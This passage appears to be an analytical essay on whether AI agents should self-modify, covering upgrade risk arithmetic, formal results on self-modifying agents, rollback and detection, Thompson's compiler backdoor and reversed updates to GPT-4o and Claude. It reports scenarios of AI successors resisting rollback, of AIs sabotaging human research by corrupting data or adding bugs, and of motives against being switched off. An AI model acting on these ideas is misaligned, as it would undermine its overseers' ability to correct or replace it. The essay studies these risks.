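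If the gains compound without limit, the agent should keep upgrading. After 100 upgrades, it has a 37 per cent chance of having nearly 14,000 times its original prospects, which is far better on average than stopping. Real gains usually shrink, though. Suppose the first upgrade adds 10 per cent and each later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. An upgrade with a 1 per cent chance of ruin has to add slightly more than 1 per cent to be worth taking, so the agent should stop after the 45th upgrade. By then it has a 64 per cent chance of being intact.

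The risks of successive changes may not be independent. If the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's verifier has a fatal blind spot, the agent still has a 99 per cent chance of being intact after 100 changes. But damage to the verifier along the way makes each later change riskier.

### What else changes the answer

An agent that already performs well has more to lose from an upgrade and less to gain. If the depot planner finds the best route on 99 per cent of days, a perfect upgrade adds only one day in a hundred, so p must exceed 0.99 if a failed upgrade means ruin. If the planner finds the best route on half of days, p need only exceed 0.5 for the same upgrade.

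Rivals and deadlines reduce the value of keeping the current version. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the depot will scrap the planner next month unless it improves. Keeping the current version is then worth 0.8 of what it would be without that threat, while a successful upgrade is worth 1.1. For the upgrade to be rational, p only has to exceed 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, so the planner can rationally accept a one-in-four chance of ruin.

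The number of remaining decisions matters when the possible loss is limited. Suppose a new search saves a minute per route but has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that costs 20 minutes per route. Someone would notice the fault after 100 routes and restore the old search, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 minutes. The expected gain is 0.9 minutes per remaining route, so the upgrade is worthwhile if at least 223 routes remain. If nobody would ever notice the fault, the expected loss would be 2 minutes per route, and the upgrade would not be worthwhile however many routes remained.

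### The value of waiting

Suppose p is 0.9, success adds 10 per cent and failure means ruin. Accepting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, so the agent would lose 1 per cent of its prospects on average. But next month it will have a test that good upgrades pass 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 5 per cent. Waiting, and then adopting the upgrade only if it passes, is worth

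0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0805

or about 8 per cent of the agent's prospects. It should wait unless the delay would cost more than that.

The value of waiting depends heavily on the quality of the test. If bad upgrades passed 70 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only about 1.5 per cent. The agent can reconsider a refusal later but can't undo an upgrade that ruins it, so when the figures are close and a good test is coming, waiting is usually better.

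### Refusing for ever

Permanent refusal is the best policy if every upgrade the agent will ever be offered can be expected to do more harm than good, no future test or proof could change that, and the agent's situation will not get worse. These are strong assumptions. Some upgrades are easy to verify, such as a faster subroutine with a proof that it gives the same results.

An agent that thinks no gain could make up for ruin may still have reason to accept an upgrade, because it can also be ruined without one, for example by a hardware failure. Suppose its risk of ruin from such dangers is 1 per cent each year, and an upgrade would halve that rate but carries a one-off 5 per cent risk of ruin. Over ten years, the agent is slightly more likely to survive if it refuses. Over eleven years or more, it is more likely to survive if it accepts.

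A permanent ban on one class of changes is easier to defend. An agent could refuse any upgrade that edits the code that scores its tests and still accept upgrades to everything else. Lenat used a similar ban when he protected some of EURISKO's code from being edited by the program.

### An agent that always chooses perfectly

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether merely having the option to self-modify could harm a rational agent. At each time step in their model, the agent acts in the world and also picks the policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. It can pick almost any policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, which is less than 1. If γ is 0.9, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before,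 and the agent's total discounted utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

The agent values an action a, after a history h of what has happened so far, at

Q(h, a) = E[u + γV(π′)]

where E is the expected value, u is the utility from this step, π′ is the policy that the action installs and V(π′) is the value of everything that follows once π′ is in charge. The agent works out V with its present utility function, even if π′ would have a different one.

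The theorem is that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose equally well in the situations it actually meets. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent could install a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, installing that successor has a lower value than keeping the current policy. The agent therefore won't install it, so the next policy is optimal too.

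Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues later strengthened this result by allowing ties, showing that even an agent that picks at random between equally good options makes only harmless changes to itself.

The result depends on the agent considering the effects of a modification. Everitt and colleagues describe an "ignorant" agent that predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it installs. It assigns the same value to keeping its code as to replacing it with nonsense, so it may damage itself by accident, which can reduce its competence without changing its goals. Another kind of agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it has a reason to install one that gives every outcome the highest possible value,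 which is a form of goal drift.

A harmless upgrade may still be useless, however. An agent that already makes the best possible choices can't learn to make better ones, so an upgrade could at most help it make the same choices faster. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each new policy would behave, but real agents have to find this out.

### An agent that almost always chooses well

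Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but let the agent choose slightly badly. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the value of its choice is never more than ε below the best available:

Q(h, chosen action) ≥ Q(h, best action) − ε

If the agent can't modify itself, it meets this standard at every step. If it can, the theorem requires only its first version to meet the standard, and the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as about

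min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t, and the second is the most the agent could lose. A loss of δ at step t, discounted to step 1, is γ^(t−1)δ. The first version may lose up to ε in total, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

Suppose the depot planner takes one step a day, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01. It might install a successor that plans perfectly for 66 days and then never plans again. On day 67 the loss is the full 10 units of future value, but discounted to day 1 it is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance would rule out a total collapse before day 918, so planners that discount the future more heavily can deteriorate faster.

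This is why changing one assumption reverses the result. If ε is zero, the first term is zero at every step. A perfect chooser rejects a successor with any flaw, however distant, so it always hands over to another perfect chooser. An almost perfect chooser can hand over to a worse one if the harm is far enough in the future, and that successor need not meet the original standard.

Measured from day 1, the total loss is still at most ε, so an agent that truly cares less about later days has lost very little. But Tětek and colleagues point out that developers may use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Those developers still want the agent to work well years later, so the collapse is a disaster for them.

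Errors in the agent's beliefs, utility function or discount factor don't grow in this way, as long as it chooses perfectly given those errors. With γ = 0.9 and predictions that are off by up to one percentage point at each step, an agent could lose up to about 1.7 of its 10 units. That is much more than 0.01, but the loss would be no larger on day 1,000 than on day 1. The beliefs in this model concern only the agent's surroundings, so misjudging what a candidate will do counts as a poor choice. Competence risk therefore belongs with the errors that can grow.

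These are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time, with no outside correction. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would perform this badly. They also doubt that knowing its own ε would necessarily help an agent, since it would reason about ε with the same imperfect judgement.

The loss is at most ε at any step where the version in use is itself an ε-optimizer. In principle, an agent can therefore prevent the exponential decline by making sure that each successor will meet the original standard whenever it runs, instead of asking only how much the successor's failures matter today. It is difficult, however, to find a test that could show this.

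### Salib's argument about goals

Salib (May 2024) gives a reason to refuse upgrades that concerns goals rather than competence. The usual argument that advanced AI could endanger people has three premises: nobody knows how to ensure that an AI's goals match its makers' (the alignment problem), a system can be highly capable whatever its goals are, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. None of these premises depends on who builds the system, so an AI that creates a more capable successor takes the same risk as people who create a capable AI.

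An AI can't ensure that its successor will serve its goal just by copying that goal. Salib imagines an AI that earns a reward for each paper clip it makes. If it gives a second AI the same kind of reward, the second earns nothing for the first one's clips, and the two compete for steel. Even if they share a single reward, the successor may learn to value the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and it learned to value collecting the keys. It kept collecting them even when it had more keys than chests.

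In the same way, the first paper-clip AI might come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it fails by the original's standard. The original can't copy its preference for bending into the successor, because that preference is spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret. Salib argues that an AI that retrains its own weights runs the same risk as one that builds a separate successor.

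The paper-clip successor is more competent than the original but has a different goal, while the depot planner with the faster search has the same goal but is less competent. Performance tests can reveal lost competence but may reveal little about goals. A less competent successor with the same goals would want someone to repair it, but one with new goals would not want to change back, as Salib noted in reply to a comment on a shorter version of his paper.

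The risks to competence and to goals both lower p, the chance that the upgrade avoids ruin. Suppose an upgrade has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the agent's competence and, independently, a 95 per cent chance of preserving its goals, and that either failure means ruin. The chance of preserving both is about 90 per cent. If a successful upgrade brings a gain of 10 per cent, the agent would accept either risk alone but should refuse the two together.

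### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI would act on this argument depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version could be a threat, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. The table gives his first estimate of the danger to people, before he considers how likely each order is.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people |
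|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the risk before gaining the other two | Waits until it can both improve and align its successors | Low |
| Improves, recognizes the risk, then solves alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improves, solves alignment, then recognizes the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Solves alignment before gaining the other two | Improves as soon as it can | High |

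He expects an AI to recognize the risk first, then become able to improve itself, then solve alignment. To recognize the risk, it must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Improving itself also requires advanced research skills. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system would not preserve its maker's goals. The evidence he had from people and language models fits this order. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research.

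Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems get to decide. He is less confident about how long the pause would last. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he said that a system slightly more capable than people might solve alignment faster than they do, and that "there are no guarantees".

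His other orders are less reassuring than his argument suggests. He says that if alignment is easier than self-improvement, people will probably solve it soon, which would make the world safer. But an AI might find it easy to preserve its own goals even if those goals are bad for people.

### Objections to Salib's argument

Many upgrades, such as faster processors, more memory or a separate calculator, put an agent's goals at little risk because they don't change its weights. One commenter on the shorter version argued that such upgrades could make an agent clever enough to prove that deeper changes are safe. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but replied that they are also less likely to transform what the agent can do. In the full paper he adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get much better hardware, which people would probably notice, and that even a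 large increase in speed could change its priorities. This is a fair answer about sudden leaps, but it is weaker against a long series of modest, well-tested steps.

An agent with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shares that goal. If so, the argument would give systems with complicated, humane goals more reason to hold back from upgrading than systems whose only goal is to make paper clips. Salib's account of learned goals partly answers this, since a simple reward can produce a complicated goal that the agent cannot see. But his account assumes that the agent learned its goals through training, which he accepts may not be true of every future design.

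People may improve AI systems whatever the systems prefer. Salib told Alan Rozenshtein in an interview that leading laboratories were deliberately building models to help with AI research. He accepts that people could improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, and calls this a serious danger. He suggests that a few capable systems might cooperate to stop further progress, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. They would have an extra motive because people tend to switch off obsolete models.

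That motive could equally work against his conclusion. A model that expects people to replace it soon gains little by staying as it is, just as the depot planner had a reason to take bigger risks when it might be scrapped. If the model thinks its own successor is more likely to share its goals than the one people would build, the risky upgrade may be its best option.

Finally, an AI may not think the decision through. Salib replies that improving oneself deliberately takes more understanding than recognizing the danger, and that accidental improvement is less reliable. The weight-editing experiments suggest that an AI can become able to change itself before it can do either. Fan's 9B model submitted a disastrous edit against its own findings. It could modify itself but not improve itself, so it isn't a counterexample to Salib's claim, but it shows that a system can make a ruinous change without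 weighing the risk properly.

### The case that AIs will improve themselves

Omohundro, unlike Salib, expected capable systems to improve themselves, though carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Like Omohundro, they reason that greater ability helps with almost any goal.

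They accept that current systems don't understand their own weights well enough to remake themselves at will. But they expect this to change, either because a system learns to understand and edit its weights or because it learns to build a kind of AI that is easier to understand. If an agent could understand its successor's goals and methods, it could check both before handing over control, and Salib's objection would be much weaker.

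Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agent to fix what it currently regards as flaws, which may not improve it by anyone else's standard. They give the example of an AI with a drive like curiosity that decides it would do better to replace the drive with a calculation of what information is worth. The AI would consider this an upgrade, but it would become less competent if the drive had been leading it to discoveries that the calculation misses.

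The disagreement is mostly about how likely an upgrade is to preserve the agent's goals. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize how much an agent could gain, while Salib emphasizes how unlikely a much more capable successor is to keep the agent's goals. Each side is more convincing about some upgrades than others. An agent has little reason to refuse a faster routine that it can prove equivalent to the old one. It has good reason to delay retraining all its weights if it can't read its own goals or test its judgement, and doesn't urgently need the upgrade.

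## How much risk do backups, isolated trials and gradual rollout remove?

Backups, isolated trials and gradual rollout remove most of the risk from failures that somebody notices in time, but almost none of the risk from other failures. A saved copy of the agent's previous version is usually easy to keep, but it helps only if someone finds out that the agent needs it. In seven faulty changes that AI companies have described, finding and reversing the fault took between four days and about five weeks, and users noticed problems that the companies' tests had missed.

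### The value of a reversible choice

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave the classic reason to delay an irreversible step when more information is coming. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the wilderness it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. The wilderness is worth 9 on average, so anyone who has to make a final decision now should build the dam. But suppose a survey next year will show what the wilderness is worth, and a year's delay reduces the dam's value to 9. Waiting then leads to either a dam worth 9 or a wilderness worth 18, an average of 13.5, compared with 10 for building now.

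Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Suppose the builders could remove the dam next year at a cost of 2, and the wilderness would fully recover. Building now would then yield either a dam worth 10 or a wilderness worth 16, an average of 13. A reversible choice can therefore bring nearly all the benefit of waiting without the delay. Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of an agent after a modification, offers the same advantage for upgrades.

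Reversibility matters even more for upgrades than for dams. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built the dam. But an agent often learns how an upgrade performs only by running it, so it may learn nothing by waiting. A reversible trial lets it learn something while keeping the choice open.

### Why detection matters most

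An upgrade that would add 10 per cent to an agent's prospects, and would destroy them all if it failed, needs a probability of success p above about 0.91. Suppose the agent keeps a copy of the incumbent, and somebody catches and undoes 95 per cent of failures at a cost of 2 per cent of the agent's prospects. The average loss from a failure is then

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069

and the agent should accept if p > 0.069/(0.1 + 0.069), or about 0.41. The table shows how this threshold changes with the share of failures caught.

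| Failures caught | p needed if restoring costs 2% | p needed if restoring is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Without detection, a backup makes no difference. The cost of restoring hardly matters either until the agent catches nearly every failure.

Detection also helps over a long series of upgrades. If each of 100 changes carries an independent 1 per cent risk of ruin, catching 95 per cent of failures raises the agent's chance of surviving them all from 37 to 95 per cent.

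However, the agent may offset this safety by taking more risks. At the same detection rate, an upgrade with a 50 per cent chance of success is a good bet on its own, but it carries a 2.5 per cent chance of ruin. After 28 such upgrades, the agent is more likely than not to have been ruined.

### Keeping the old version within reach

A saved copy has to include everything that determines the agent's behaviour, including its memory, prompts, tools and surrounding code as well as its weights. Saving only the instructions for rebuilding the old version is riskier, because they may be incomplete. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes an attempt to reproduce the compiler supplied with Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. A compiler turns source code into a file that a computer can run. The Fedora project had not recorded all the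 information needed to recreate an identical copy of the compiler easily.

If the agent discovers the damage ten upgrades later, restoring an undamaged copy discards those ten upgrades too. The restored version may also repeat the mistake. Given the same records, the depot planner would rewrite its old search in the same way, so it needs a record of what went wrong as well as its old code.

Isolated trials, in which the candidate can't affect anything outside the test, need to run under many realistic conditions. A fault that appears on one day in 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a 100-day trial.

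The agent can also give every task to both versions, act only on the current version's answers and look at the cases where the two disagree. This roughly doubles the computation. It also requires a way to tell which answer is better, because a good upgrade will disagree with the current version too. For the depot planner, adding up the driving times would show which answer is better. Disagreements about events ten years away are much harder to settle.

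In a staged release, the candidate handles a small share of the work at first, then gradually takes over the rest. Starting small limits the harm from a fault, but it also provides little evidence. Suppose drivers complain about 2 per cent of routes, and a faulty upgrade spoils another 0.8 per cent. Over 1,000 routes, complaints would rise from about 20 to 28, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 routes, they would rise from about 200 to 280, which would be unlikely to be chance. A fault that takes months to do harm could pass every stage.

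Finally, an outside party can hold the saved copy and the power to restore it. That party must also be able to stop the running version, and it needs its own evidence about how that version performs. When Fan's 27B model withdrew edits to its own weights, for example, it relied partly on a test that the researchers' software ran. An outside party that relies on the agent's own reports could miss the same faults as the agent. It could also undo a good upgrade because it doesn't understand the new version's answers.

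### Practising on damaged copies

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that an AI prepare for damage by simulating it. In these "wisdom tournaments", the AI would work out how it would behave with different knowledge or altered ways of thinking. It might imagine itself running on unreliable hardware, with random changes to its software and false information about the world. If the simulated version failed, the AI would look for a general habit of reasoning that would have saved it, without using its knowledge of the right answer. Yudkowsky hoped that a mind trained to resist artificial errors would also be better at resisting natural ones.

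He considered it "vastly unsafe" to run a damaged version directly, especially if the damage affected its goals, and he regarded a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) as only one small barrier. His best idea was for the AI to imagine a "shadowself" whose thoughts it could read and stop, but which could not read the AI's own. He would add one layer of protection built for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, he would take that as a signal to give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently. He thought tests of reasoning alone, with the goals left unchanged, would pose little threat.

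Yudkowsky offered this as a design idea, not an experimental result. An agent can also use deliberate damage more simply, to estimate its detection rate. If it plants 100 faults in copies of itself and its checks catch 95, the true rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent. With the figures above, the p it needs could then be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.56. The estimate could still be much too high for real faults, because an agent can't plant kinds of damage it has never thought of.

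### When rollback fails

Rollback can't help if nobody notices the damage. Without a warning, the depot planner would keep its faster search for years, and a model that had become worse at judging evidence could still do well on exams.

Even when there are signs of trouble, the damaged version may be the one that decides whether to restore the incumbent. In the earlier example, a self-test that shared an upgrade's blind spot missed 70 per cent of bad upgrades. An agent that relied on such a test would need a p above 0.88, almost as high as with no backup. One remedy is to restore the incumbent automatically after a fixed time unless the candidate passes a test that it does not run itself. The incumbent would then return even if the candidate were too damaged to ask for help.

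The successor may also prefer not to be rolled back. If its goals have changed, restoring the incumbent would work against its new goals, as Salib noted. A successor with the same goals may also resist if it overrates its own judgement and expects the incumbent to serve those goals less well.

An agent may want safeguards that its future self can't defeat. Yudkowsky suggested a "flight recorder" that writes a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. He argued that a safeguard is less useful if it blocks only what the future self believes to be wrong, because it is mainly needed when the future self is mistaken. He was concerned about changed goals, but the same reasoning applies to damaged competence.

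Restoring an agent does not undo what it has already done. Restoring a trading program's old code, for example, does not recover the money it lost. The calculation above assumed that a caught failure reduces the agent's prospects by only 2 per cent. If the candidate reduces them by 30 per cent before anyone stops it, p must exceed about 0.77, even with 95 per cent of failures caught. The agent therefore has to catch most failures, and catch them before they do much damage.

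### Damage that survives a rebuild

Rebuilding an agent from clean source code fails to remove damage if the program that does the rebuilding is also damaged. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how this can happen with a C compiler. The compiler was written in C, so an existing compiler had to translate each new version.

Thompson began with a harmless example. To teach the compiler a new symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes into its source code that the symbol stands for character number 11. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The number then remains only in the executable, which copies it into each new version of the compiler it produces.

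A hidden fault can survive in the same way. Thompson's attack had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added code accepting a password he knew.
2. He made it recognize its own source code as well, and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself.
3. He compiled and installed this version, then removed the changes from the source.

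Anyone who read the compiler's source would now find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the installed compiler would produce another corrupted compiler. Inspecting the executable might not help either. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* says that Thompson's compiler also rigged the tool the victim used to inspect it.

Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling, based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose someone distrusts a compiler, A, whose maker says it came from compiling its own source code, s, with itself. They compile s with a different compiler, T, to get a new compiler, X. They then compile s with X and compare the result with A bit by bit.

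X and A will usually be different files, because different compilers made them. But if A is a faithful translation of s, then X and A are two translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with A gives A, so compiling it with X should give A too. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, the result won't match A, unless T inserts the same code.

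The check requires that s, once compiled, always produces the same output from the same input, and that T translates s correctly. T can be slow, and can even contain malicious code that doesn't affect the result. A match shows only that s is an accurate description of A, so someone still has to read s to find out whether it is any good.

Wheeler tried double-compiling on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted with Thompson's attack. The corrupted compiler could reproduce itself exactly from clean source, so it passed the usual self-test, but double-compiling exposed the corruption. The check also worked on GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

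Double-compiling also exposed an accidental error in tcc, a small C compiler. tcc had passed the self-test, but double-compiling it gave a different result. After much effort, Wheeler traced part of the difference to an error in how tcc handled certain numbers, which made it write longer instructions than it needed. The self-test had missed the error because the same faulty compiler had produced both files. The error was on tcc's list of known defects, but Wheeler learned this only after tracking it down.

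An agent could use double-compiling on the code around its model, but not directly on its weights. No readable source code determines the weights, and two training runs often produce different ones, so a bit-by-bit comparison would not reveal tampering. Yet a retrained network can inherit damage much as Thompson's compiler did. If the agent's damaged model writes or grades the examples that train its replacement, its poor judgement can carry over even if the training code is sound. A different model could regrade the examples, but a disagreement would not show which model was wrong. Restoring a copy saved before the damage avoids the problem, if somebody knows when the damage began.

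### Updates that people reversed

The best evidence about detection comes from changes that people made to AI products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

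OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users had responded well.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million, and few agents have as many people to notice their faults. The update arguably changed the model's aims more than its abilities, but tests can likewise miss a lost ability if nobody has thought to measure it.

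Three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models later that year were harder to find. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), all three were in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of its requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August spread the fault, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
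- From 25 August, an error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- In late August, engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had also been hiding another fault, which sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration.

Anthropic had used benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups. It says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month.

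Much the same happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about its performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints it had investigated to three changes. One made the model think less by default, a deliberate compromise that the company later called a mistake. Another was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The third told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

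The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

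| Change | Start | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | At least 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: missing likely words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code: less thinking | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
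| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

These cases can't supply the detection rate the calculation needs, because they include only faults that somebody found. They do show that a fault can pass many kinds of test and stay in use for weeks, even when many people are ready to complain. Those people could also compare the new version with their experience of the old one. An agent that works alone, or on tasks where mistakes take years to appear, would have less help noticing faults.

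A better model may find faults that its predecessor misses. When Anthropic later had two versions of Claude review the code behind the Claude Code bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it could see the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug that people had already found is weak evidence, but an upgrade that makes an agent better at reviewing code could make its later upgrades safer.

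## Does the risk of damage slow recursive self-improvement?

The risk of damage slows recursive self-improvement more when faults take a long time to appear than when a quick test can reveal them. It could delay or slow a takeoff, a period in which AI systems improve much faster than people alone could improve them, but there is little evidence that it would prevent one. Some companies already have AI writing code faster than people can check it, and they have handed much of the checking to AI as well.

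### A cycle of making and checking

Suppose each round of improvement takes ten days, eight to produce a change and two to verify it. If AI makes production ten times faster, a round takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, so the whole process is only about 3.6 times faster. In general, if verification takes a share v of the original round and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1/(v + (1 − v)/s)

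times faster. However large s gets, this can't exceed 1/v. With v at a fifth, the limit is five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and they first applied it to programs in which only part of the work can run in parallel.

Many changes fail verification. If one in four passes, each accepted change takes 40 days at the old speed and at least eight at the new one, so the process still becomes at most five times faster. But AI may also change the success rate. If it produces changes so carelessly that only one in eight passes, the limit falls to 2.5 times. If its ideas are good enough for half to pass, the limit rises to ten times.

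Flaws that pass verification waste more time. Suppose now that every change passes, but one in twenty has a hidden flaw that appears 30 days later, however quickly the agent produces changes. The agent then restores the last sound version and loses everything it has built since. On average, it makes 19 sound changes, then a flawed one, then loses 30 days. This takes 230 days at the old speed and 70 if production takes no time, so the agent is at most 3.3 times faster.

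The agent could also spend less time verifying changes and accept more flaws. The table shows how many sound changes it would keep per 100 days if production took no time.

| Time verifying each change | Accepted changes with a flaw | If flaws appear after 5 days | If flaws appear after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 20 | 42 | 27 |
| 1 day | 1 in 10 | 60 | 23 |

Hasty checking pays when flaws appear within days, but not when they take a month.

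### Why the brake might be strong

Turchin regards testing as the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. He reports that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a new version of a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. He also cites a 2015 review by Yampolskiy that lists the accumulation of bugs as one obstacle to self-improvement. An undetected bug passes to every later version and becomes harder to remove with each new layer of changes.

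More computers can't shorten every test because, as Turchin points out, some processes in the world run at a fixed speed. A forecast of next year's traffic, for example, takes a year to check.

Computing power can also run short. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that a large workforce of AI researchers would have more ideas than computing power to test them. It adds that as models become more complex, improvements that don't interfere with earlier ones get harder to find. The essay's view that AI does only routine coding is out of date, but neither argument depends on it.

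*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Some of those experiments were searches for new ideas rather than checks on existing ones, so the estimate doesn't show how much computing power went to verification.

Turchin thinks an AI could still become far more capable than people despite the need for testing. He expects diminishing returns from each kind of improvement, but thinks that gains of different kinds could multiply. If an agent gained only 20 per cent at each of the thirty or so sublevels he describes, and the gains did multiply, it would become 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times better. He argues that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence this way even if no improvement helped it find the next.

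### Why the brake might be weak

Turchin's chess test takes a day on one computer, but 100 computers could do it in about 15 minutes. When individual trials are short, a large sample requires more computing power rather than more time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that research in general can speed up even as each improvement requires more work than the last, because more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

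Some improvements are also easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old, and timing it shows how much faster it is. By the company's own measurements, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

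But these easy gains may run out first. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts one process's use to almost nothing, the total falls by nearly half, and then progress stalls until something improves the other process. The researchers call such a burst a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) respond to claims that AI agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples.

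Frequent failure doesn't prevent progress either. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, although two of the most active contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. A population of versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, can tolerate such failures, but they are riskier for a single agent that installs each change in itself.

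Competition can make a risky upgrade rational, as it did for the planner that might be scrapped, but it could also lead to fewer upgrades. Turchin suggests that an agent whose rival spends no time on self-improvement may make only a few small, predictable changes, because lengthy optimization would leave it less time to compete.

### When improvements feed back

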